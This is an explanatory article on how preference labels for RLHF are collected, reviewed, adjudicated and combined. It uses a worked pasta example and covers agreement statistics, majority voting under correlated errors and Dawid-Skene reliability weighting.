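# Multi-stage human feedback: how successive raters check preference data before it is used to train AI models

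## How human ratings are collected and checked before training

In multi-stage human feedback, human judgments of an AI model's outputs pass through more than one person before a developer trains a model on them. A rater, called an annotator in many papers, typically reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better, and sometimes by how much, as a preference label. Any single label may be wrong, so developers and the data vendors that recruit raters for them add checks, such as collecting several ratings of the same pair, having one rater review another's work, or sending disputed pairs to someone more senior.

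People tend to confuse three questions about such checks: whether the raters agree with one another, whether their label is right, and whether training on the labels improves the model. Raters can agree on a wrong label, and training on accurate labels doesn't always make a visible difference to the model.

### From a label to a deployed model

Developers use most preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*: raters compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then tunes a language model to score highly on the reward model.

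A reward model is a language model altered so that it outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, Meta's account of its chat model of that year, trained theirs with a standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The σ term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the chosen response. If the two responses score the same, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the score of the chosen response relative to the other, even when the label is wrong, because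 no term in the formula depends on whether the label is correct.

Touvron and colleagues also asked raters how strongly they preferred their chosen response, and trained the reward models to score the two responses further apart when the preference was strong. Their helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", close to the 50% expected by chance.

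Once the developer has a reward model, it can sample many responses from the chat model, keep the highest-scoring one and train on it, or it can adjust the chat model step by step with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Touvron and colleagues did both. Users then talk to the resulting model, and no rater checks its answers before users see them. So when developers say that people check feedback before deployment, they mean that people check the labels before training.

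Errors and biases that get past the checks tend to spread. Zhao (2026), in the university lecture *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, says that a reward model learns what raters preferred, including their biases. Zhao also covers methods that skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, which leaves the developer with no separate reward model to audit. Human labels now often guide machine labeling too. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models produced a large "silver" set of labels guided by a smaller "gold" set that people had verified, so an error in a gold label could in principle affect many silver ones.

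### One pair from start to finish

Suppose a model gives two responses to the prompt "Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains?" Response A is four paragraphs long. It explains that air pressure falls with altitude, offers tips about lids and pressure cookers, and wrongly gives the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres as about 80 °C. Response B gives the same explanation in three sentences, with the correct boiling point of about 90 °C. The developer's guidelines rank factual accuracy above detail, so the developer wants the label "B better".

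*Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides collection into four steps, three of which come before human labelling: gathering prompts, generating responses and filtering the responses.

Project staff must also choose the raters. At this qualification stage, they decide whether to admit candidates based on their answers to test items. For *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, candidates had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs correctly, according to an answer key supplied by professional artists. Touvron and colleagues set four tests. One had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team's own preferences on more than 26. *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, added a compulsory calibration phase with individual feedback, after which only raters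 who agreed closely enough with expert labels went on to live work. The qualification stage produces a list of raters who judge as the answer key does. If the people who wrote the key unduly favored long answers, the test would select raters who do the same.

Ines, who passed, gives the first rating. She sees the prompt, the guidelines, and the two responses without the names of the models that wrote them. She uses the six-point scale from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. The scale runs from −3 (A much better) to 3 (B much better), with −1 and 1 meaning slightly better. It has no zero, so she cannot record a tie. Ines finds A more thorough and records −2, with a sentence saying why.

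Paul and Dana then rate the pair independently, using the same material Ines had but without seeing what she decided. Paul looks up the boiling point and records 2. Dana records −1. All three ratings go to the next stage, each with a short justification.

Project staff often hide control items, to which they already know the answer, among the real pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video-generation project, used 5% of its pairs as control items and discarded the data of any rater who failed them. These items catch inattentive raters, but they would not catch Ines, who read both answers carefully and preferred the wrong one.

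Escalation often follows a fixed rule based only on the ratings. In this pipeline, a pair goes to two more raters if two of its ratings differ by more than 2. Ines and Paul differ by 4, so the pair goes to Omar and Ruth, again without the earlier ratings. Omar rates it −1 and Ruth rates it 2. The raters now favor the answer with the error by three to two.

Some pipelines would stop here. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three ratings closest to one another. On the pasta pair, that rule would keep −2, −1 and −1 and drop as outliers the ratings from Paul and Ruth, the two raters who noticed the mistake. The final label would be "A slightly better".

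In the invented pipeline, the pair goes to a reviewer instead. The reviewer sees the responses, the provisional label "A slightly better" and the five justifications, and can approve, change or reject the label. Ruth mentions the wrong temperature in her justification. The reviewer looks it up, changes the label to "B better" and sends the pair on with a note. A reviewer in a hurry might well have approved the majority's choice, especially since seeing an existing label can bias a person's judgment towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

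What reviewers catch depends largely on what the developer asks them to check. Touvron and colleagues told reviewers to approve only work that was consistent with the conversation, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no writing errors and broke no safety rule. Reviewers could make small edits themselves, but rejected work that needed major changes and gave feedback on it. These criteria suit answers written by raters much better than choices between two answers, because a choice contains no writing to correct. They also don't cover factual accuracy, so Response A would meet all four despite its wrong boiling point.

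The reviewer has overruled three of the five raters, so the pair now goes to adjudication, where another rater makes the final decision. This adjudicator has a physics degree and sees both responses, all five ratings with their reasons, and the reviewer's note. The adjudicator chooses 2, "B better".

Staff then filter the whole batch, removing pairs that raters marked as unusable and, in many projects, pairs on which raters disagreed too much. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the raters could not reach a consensus. HPSv3 collected 9 to 19 ratings for each pair in its main dataset and trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' common choice exceeded 95%. A rule that strict would delete the pasta pair, which is a useful example of a long, confident answer misleading people who had passed the test. The invented pipeline exempts adjudicated pairs, so it keeps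 this one.

The delivered data reduces all of this to a few fields: the prompt, B as the chosen response, A as the rejected one, and perhaps the strength of the preference. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with the buyer discarding a larger share of the early ones while both sides are still settling what they want. Touvron and colleagues collected labels weekly because their chat model kept changing, and a reward model is less accurate on kinds of response that were not in its training data. If checking is slow, even excellent labels may arrive after the developer has replaced the model they were collected for.

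Developers often receive a label without the ratings behind it. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare different groups of raters on the same items but could use only two of four datasets. Of the other two, one had a single participant for each conversation, and the other contained combined scores without rater identities. A developer who receives only "B better" cannot tell the pasta pair from one on which five people agreed at once.

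### Three designs, usually mixed

Underneath the detail there are three basic designs, and they differ in what the later person knows.

In independent repeat rating, several people answer the same question separately, and their answers are combined by a vote or an average. The method works only if no rater sees another's answer. Ines, Paul, Dana, Omar and Ruth were rating in this way.

In successive review, another person checks a single label or a provisional majority. The reviewer can use what earlier raters found, as happened with Ruth's note about the temperature, but the reviewer's opinion is then no longer independent evidence.

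In adjudication, someone with the authority to settle disagreements between raters decides the contested pair. A pair reaches this step only if the raters disagree about it. If all five raters had accepted the incorrect figure of 80 °C, the escalation rule would not have sent the pair to the physicist.

Some teams have the original raters settle disagreements by discussion instead of using an adjudicator. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, had two authors score every response. If their scores differed by two or more points on any dimension, they had to exchange scores and written reasons and agree on a final score, which could be one that neither had given. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three raters with doctorates ranked research reports independently, discussed any conflict, and discarded the item if they still could not agree.

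Published pipelines usually combine these designs. For example, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three independent ratings, two more where raters disagreed strongly, and at least two human reviews of each annotation. It is hard to tell how much each component contributed, because a dataset's final quality reflects all of them.

Developers and vendors disclose little about how they collect and check preference data. Lambert calls the careful collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all their human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it. Academic datasets are better documented, but gaps remain. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text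 datasets of all kinds, of which 314 reported human annotation or validation. Among those using human annotation, 41% described a step for validating the annotations, 18% a qualification test and 9% control questions. Where several labels were combined into one, 34% reported a majority vote and 14% a decision by a skilled person, while the method was unknown in 46%.

### How a label can be wrong

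The pasta pair drew three wrong votes, and each could have a different cause.

Dana's error was random. She skimmed the paragraph with the temperature in it, and if she saw the pair again the next morning, she would choose B. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that disagreement is mostly of this harmless kind when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that records those views accurately. These conditions are likely to hold when raters check a boiling point, and less likely to hold when they judge whether a response is "helpful."

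Omar's vote came from an individual bias, a systematic tendency that the other raters do not share. He cooks, and in every batch he favours answers with practical tips, so he would choose A again if asked.

Ines takes length as a sign of care, and so do most of the people the vendor hires. A tendency that many raters have in common is called a shared bias. This example is invented, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among common errors in preference data that longer answers look more helpful and that raters prefer fluent wrong answers.

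The file records these three votes as −1, −1 and −2, and the vendor can't identify their causes from the numbers alone. It could find Dana's error by showing her the pair again. To find Omar's bias, it would have to compare his ratings with those of other raters over many pairs. Neither method would reveal Ines's mistake, because she is consistent and her colleagues agree with her. The vendor would need to check her answer against a source outside the rater pool, such as a table of boiling points.

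Effects on ratings that are independent from rater to rater and centred on a stable preference act as noise, so averaging more ratings reduces them. A persistent shift in one direction remains after averaging, even if every rater works alone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* while developing a hypothesis about raters who work under strain.

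Reliability is the degree to which repeating the rating gives the same result. If the vendor sent the pasta pair to five new raters from the same pool, and a majority again chose A, the label "A slightly better" would look reliable. Validity is the degree to which the rating measures what it is meant to measure. The guidelines put accuracy first, but "A slightly better" mostly measures length, so the label is invalid even if new raters repeat it. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person's answers may be consistent and reflect real preferences, but they concern a different quality from the one the developer had in mind.

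Klie and colleagues consider reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity. They add that nobody can measure validity directly, so dataset makers use agreement between raters as a proxy.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters who guess will also agree some of the time, and how often depends on how lopsided their answers are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

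kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of items on which the two raters would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and agree on 70. The table shows kappa when each rater chooses A half the time and when each chooses A 80% of the time.

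| | Each chooses A 50% of the time | Each chooses A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 35 pairs | 65 pairs |
| Both choose B | 35 pairs | 5 pairs |
| They differ | 30 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Expected agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.32 ≈ 0.06 |

The raw agreement rate is the same in both cases, but one rater's choice predicts the other's much better when the raters choose A half the time. Knowing that one of them chose A then raises the chance that the other did from 50% to 70%. When the raters choose A 80% of the time, it raises the chance only from 80% to 81%.

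Answers in preference data can be lopsided. Jha reports that the labels in MultiPref, a dataset labelled by both crowdworkers and experts, favour the second response by 1.78 to 1. If two raters each favoured the second response by that ratio, with no ties, 70% agreement between them would give a kappa of about 0.35.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement is misleading when raters give nearly every item the same answer. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but chance alone predicts 99.5%, so kappa is exactly 0. Because nearly all the pairs were fine, the raters had almost no opportunity to show that they could tell a good pair from a bad one, and the kappa of 0 doesn't show that they were unreliable. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*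 (2026) omits kappa for this reason and gives raw agreement with two alternative coefficients. Reporting kappa, raw agreement and the share of each answer together serves readers best.

Verbal labels for kappa values warrant some caution. One popular scale calls 0.40 "fair" and anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but Klie and colleagues point out that these boundaries are arbitrary. For more than two raters, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which also compare the raters' agreement with what chance would produce.

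Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, so on a graded scale, ratings of 1 and 2 count as much as ratings of −3 and 3. Quadratic weighting multiplies each disagreement by the square of the distance between the ratings, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. The weighted total is then compared with the total expected by chance.

These coefficients measure only how much raters agree, so they can't show whether the raters are right about boiling points. Five raters can be compared two at a time in ten ways, and on the pasta pair, four of those ten comparisons show agreement about which response is better. If Paul and Ruth had also missed the error, all ten would have shown agreement, and the pair would have raised the dataset's measured reliability.

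Agreement between raters also depends on when it is measured. The three raters in *DeepResearch RewardBench* agreed 63% of the time when they ranked the reports separately and about 85% after discussion, so only the first figure measures independent judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports kappas of 0.814 to 0.939 for pairs of human raters, but warns that the raters had already discussed the conflicting cases, so the figures show how well the final labels match rather than how reliably people would produce them independently.

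## Errors of individual raters and the effect of independent repeat ratings

Random slips like Dana's on the pasta pair show up when the same person rates the same pair twice, but few projects arrange this. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people rarely rate the same output twice in the more widely used preference datasets.

### How often raters repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own choices. Participants compared two answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT, one written with access to their stored memories and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first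 called an answer "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so nobody else was better placed to know their preferences, yet they failed to repeat about a third of their choices. Because the sample is small, the 68% repeat rate has a standard error of at least 5 points. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, although it fits the Llama 2 result that slight preferences are harder to predict.

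On a simple model, a repeat rate of 68% implies that 20% of ratings, rather than 32%, go against the rater's own usual preference. The model assumes that each participant has a usual preference on each pair and reports it with probability q, independently on the two days, and it treats every mismatch as a reversal. The two answers match if both follow the usual preference or both go against it, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" label. That gives a cleaner test, but the 72.8% accuracy they report applies to the clearer comparisons.

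A rater's numerical scores can change a lot when they rate the same material again. In PRISM, a preference dataset with a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same greeting and reply at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored near-identical material twice, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, some raters saw two prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, and their two ratings differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time.

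The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half, so averaging everyone's scores gives a more lenient result than using the more consistent raters alone. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

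When the question changes, one rater's answers can be as inconsistent as those of two different raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students on a graduate course label 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, with two students on each item. When the students chose between two responses or declared no preference, partners agreed 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. The same students also scored each response separately from 1 to 5, at a different time. The preferences implied by their scores matched their own direct choices only 60% of the time, though the kappa was somewhat higher, at 0.50. Part of the mismatch comes from ties, since two responses can easily get the same score out of 5. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, the match rises to 88%.

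Incomplete reading probably explains some rating errors. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs and recorded which parts raters uncovered with the mouse. Three people judged each pair. Raters who reread a response tended to agree more with the others, while longer reading time was associated with lower agreement, possibly because those pairs were harder. Raters also tended to skip the later parts of responses, so several could miss the same mistake near the end of a long response even if they rated independently.

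### Agreement in the early preference datasets

Most early projects measured agreement between different people and did not retest the same person. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement. Pairs of raters agreed 38% of the time when judging the sentiment of a text and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with the raters 44% of the time on sentiment and 38% on summaries. OpenAI obtained these figures by sending 5% of its queries to five raters each.

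OpenAI's next summarization project trained its raters more closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly compared their choices with the researchers'. Raters now chose between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%. They agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. On one subset, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons first.

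Stiennon and colleagues also tested repeat rating. Where they had enough ratings of the same comparison, they took the most common choice of three raters, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons in the same time. Whether that was the better use of the money depends on how the labels affect the trained model, which can't be judged from the accuracy of each label alone.

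*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the screened raters who produced the training data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who were not screened and produced no training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. OpenAI screened raters for their ability to spot harmful outputs and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, and these qualities don't necessarily make raters agree more.

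Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers selected crowdworkers mainly by the quality of their writing, let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" largely for themselves, and relied on what they called the "wisdom of the crowd". The researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, and the two groups agreed about 63% of the time.

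The largest preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels. This is probably because a model fits one scoring rule to tens of thousands of labels, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Training therefore averages across raters to some extent, even if each pair is rated only once. This averaging does not remove errors that raters share, such as the crowdworkers' frequent preference for responses with broken web links.

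### What a majority vote gains

Suppose three people independently rate a pair of responses, and each has a 70% chance of choosing the better one. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, where the factor of 3 is there because any one of the three could be wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

With five raters, the majority is right when five, four or three of them are right:

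0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

Two extra raters raise accuracy by 8.4 points, and the next two add only 5.3. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of individual accuracy.

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
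| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 describes how the number of voters affects the accuracy of a majority vote. If voters decide independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. Accuracy falls as voters are added if each is more likely wrong than right, so a majority vote of nine raters who are each right 40% of the time produces a worse label than one of them would alone. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a tutorial on combining labels, notes that a simple majority vote implicitly assumes equally reliable raters, since it counts every vote the same.

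The result from Stiennon and colleagues comes close to what independent errors would produce. If two raters agree 72% of the time, and both have the same chance p of giving the right answer, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72 and p is about 0.83. A majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time. It would agree about 78% of the time with a researcher who is also right 83% of the time, and the observed figure was 77%. In this calculation, "right" can only mean the answer on which raters and researchers tend to converge, because the researchers had trained the raters to judge as they did. A preference that both groups shared would count as correct, so the result doesn't show that the majority was right 92% of the time.

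The calculation also unrealistically assumes that every pair is equally difficult. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a long and confident answer hides an error. Their average accuracy is still 70%. A majority of five is right on 94.2% of the ordinary pairs but only 16.3% of the misleading ones, so overall accuracy is 78.6% instead of 83.7%. A majority of a thousand raters would get nearly all the ordinary pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so overall accuracy would still be only about 80%.

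*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In the invented example, that probability is one-fifth. The project's control items would show only the average accuracy of 70%, which looks safely above half.

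### When raters make the same mistakes

In that example, the raters never saw one another's answers, yet their errors were correlated because the same pairs misled all of them. Hiding earlier ratings prevents one rater from copying another but doesn't make their errors statistically independent. For graded scores, a short formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of repeat ratings.

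Let each rating equal the pair's correct value plus an error. The errors have variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. When n ratings are added together, the variance of the total error has n variance terms, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) covariance terms, each equal to r s². Dividing the total by n to get the mean divides its variance by n²:

variance of the mean error = s² (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

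With r = 0, this is the familiar s²/n, and five raters cut the variance to a fifth. With r = 0.3 and n = 5, it is s² × 2.2 / 5 = 0.44 s². To find out how many independent raters would do as well, set s² divided by that number equal to 0.44 s². The answer is 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3. In general:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

As the number of raters n grows, the equivalent number of independent raters approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between raters. At r = 0.3, this limit is about 3.3. Ten raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.26. *Odds Law* points out that even a correlation of 0.1 makes a thousand voters equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

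Suppose one rating on the scale from −3 to 3 has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1.5 points. Averaging the ratings of five independent raters reduces the error to 0.67 points, but if the raters' errors are correlated at r = 0.3, it falls only to 1.0. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of raters would leave an error of about 0.8 points.

Rearranging the formula separates the part that averaging removes from the part that remains:

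variance of the mean error = r s² + (1 − r) s² / n

The term divided by n comes from errors specific to one rater. It includes Dana's lapses, and also Omar's taste for practical tips if the other raters on the pair have different tastes. The remaining term, r s², comes from errors that raters share, such as the preference for length that Ines has in common with most of her colleagues. This term doesn't depend on n, so hiring more people from the same pool doesn't reduce it.

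Omar's bias averages out only if the other ratings come from people who lack it. If he alone rates a thousand pairs, every label carries his taste. If the same five people rate the whole dataset, it carries the average of their tastes, and rotating raters works better. The correlation can also miss a shared bias altogether. If the longer response always appeared in the same position, and every rater scored every pair half a point too far towards it regardless of how much longer it was, all the errors would shift by a constant. This would not change the correlation, which measures how errors vary together around their average.

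For a choice between two responses, the correlation alone doesn't determine how often a majority of three raters is right, because that also depends on how often all three err together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies three language models giving share-trading advice, therefore assumes a particular distribution of difficulty. Under this assumption, accuracy falls steadily from the Condorcet figure to that of one voter as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. Raters who are each right 70% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would then reach 73.2% with three votes and 74.4% with five. With independent errors they would reach 78.4% and 83.7%, so the correlation removes most of the gain from voting. If the three models' errors had been independent, their majority would be expected to be right 64.9% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and the majority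 was right 59.9% of the time.

Researchers need an answer key to measure how correlated errors are, because without one they can't distinguish shared mistakes from shared knowledge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used three sets of language-inference questions, which ask, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as the key. Nine language models answered 1,000 questions from each set. On the main set, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. When all nine agreed, their answer matched the key about 91% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

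These are models, and Kohli lists higher effective numbers for humans on the three sets, between 4.0 and 5.8. But the answer key came from a human majority, so a mistake that most people made would count as correct and would not show up in the human figures. The correlation that matters for preference data is between errors measured against the guidelines.

### Estimating which raters are reliable

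If raters differ in accuracy, a vote that counts them equally wastes information. Control items can show who is accurate, but a project needs many of them to measure each person well. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate each person's error rates without any known answers. They had patient records in mind, where several observers may record different answers and the true one is unknown.

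Dawid-Skene estimation is used when neither the right labels nor the raters' error rates are known. It starts with a guess at the labels and estimates each rater's error rate by comparing their ratings with that guess. It then uses the error rates to work out which labels are probably right, and repeats the two steps to improve both estimates.

Suppose Ruth, Dana and Omar each rate the same 80 pairs. All three agree on 43. Ruth disagrees with the other two on 7, Dana does on 15, and Omar does on the remaining 15. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that A and B are equally likely to be right and that each rater is as accurate when A is right as when B is.

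1. Guess the true labels. The usual starting point is the majority vote, so Ruth is provisionally wrong on her 7 solitary pairs.

2. Estimate each rater's error rate. Ruth matches the provisional labels on 73 of 80 pairs, or 91%. Dana and Omar each match on 65, or 81%.

3. Reweight the votes. On the 7 pairs where Ruth stands alone, either she is right and two less accurate people are wrong, or she is wrong and they are right. The chances are 0.9125 × 0.1875² = 0.032 and 0.0875 × 0.8125² = 0.058. Ruth is therefore right with probability 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.058), or about 36%. The majority still looks more likely, but no longer certain.

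4. Repeat. Each of the 7 pairs now counts as 36% of a correct answer for Ruth and 64% of one for Dana and Omar, and the other pairs get probabilities in the same way. The new estimates put Dana and Omar at 78% and leave Ruth at 91%. With these values, the probability that Ruth is right on her solitary pairs rises to 44%, then 48%, and on the fourth pass 51%.

At that point the method begins to favour Ruth's answer over Dana and Omar's. The estimates settle at 95% for Ruth and 75% each for Dana and Omar, which gives Ruth a 68% chance of being right when both of the others disagree with her. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm a "slow but sure" way to reach the estimates that best fit the data.

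Ruth agrees with Dana and with Omar on 58 pairs each, but Dana and Omar agree with each other on only 50. If the raters' errors are independent, Ruth is probably the most accurate, because she is the one the others agree with most often.

That reasoning fails when raters share errors. Suppose instead that Dana and Omar both favour long answers while Ruth checks facts, so that Ruth disagrees with both of them on 27 pairs, and Dana and Omar are each the lone dissenter on 5. The same calculation then gives Dana and Omar an accuracy of 93% and Ruth 62%. It gives less weight to the only rater who checked facts, because agreement from a shared preference for length looks the same in the ratings as agreement from shared accuracy.

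The full Dawid-Skene method replaces each rater's single accuracy with a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. It records how often the rater gives each answer when the true answer is A, B or a tie. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), these separate rates helped more when the raters' errors depended on the true category. With three ratings per item and a mixture of expert and mediocre raters, majority voting recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. When errors depended on the true category, majority voting recovered 79.4% and Dawid-Skene 88.1%. A rule that gave each rater one overall weight did no better than majority voting in either case.

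Real errors can be correlated, which makes them harder to correct. On Kohli's panels of language models, Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers. Reweighting can identify a careless rater in a group whose errors are otherwise unrelated, but it can't add an independent opinion to a group that has none.

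### Reliability weighting in preference training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid-Skene estimation to preference data and trained models on the result. They used 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, labelled by 227 people, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They reduced every judgment to "A better", "B better" or "tie", estimated a confusion matrix for each rater, and chose the most probable true label for each pair, dropping the pairs where that label was a tie.

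They also weighted the remaining pairs in training by how strongly the raters who picked a side agreed, with reliable raters counting for more. The weight starts from 1 minus the vote's entropy, which measures how evenly the vote is divided. With four equally reliable raters, a 4–0 vote scores 1, a 3–1 vote about 0.19 and a 2–2 vote 0. Another formula then reduces these differences.

Ties make up 29% of the estimated labels in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, compared with 12% in both when votes are simply combined. The reliability score averages a rater's accuracy over the three true labels, including ties, so someone who never recorded a tie but was otherwise perfect would score only 0.67. The average score was 0.65 in MultiPref and 0.62 in HelpSteer2, and these figures should not be read as how often raters picked the better response. The lowest scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people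 who had rated too few pairs for a stable estimate.

Huang and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three methods that need no separate reward model. They compared the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks on which a language model judges answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known of the three, Llama trained on MultiPref improved from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%.

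The reliability-aware version scored higher in 32 of 36 comparisons across both datasets, both models and all three methods. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came from one method, SimPO, which had done very badly on HelpSteer2 without the added step. On that dataset, the reliability-aware version of SimPO raised Llama's unadjusted win rate from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the 31.6% Llama had scored before any of this training. All four declines were small and occurred on Qwen.

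To separate the two components, Huang and colleagues removed each in turn from the DPO runs with Llama on MultiPref.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary combined votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary votes, with pair weights | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary votes, after dropping low-confidence ratings | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Estimated labels, without pair weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
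| Estimated labels, with pair weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated labels, and weighting the pairs helped only when those labels were used. On Arena-Hard, though, dropping the 4% of ratings that people had marked as "not confident" or a "random guess" did almost as well as estimating the labels.

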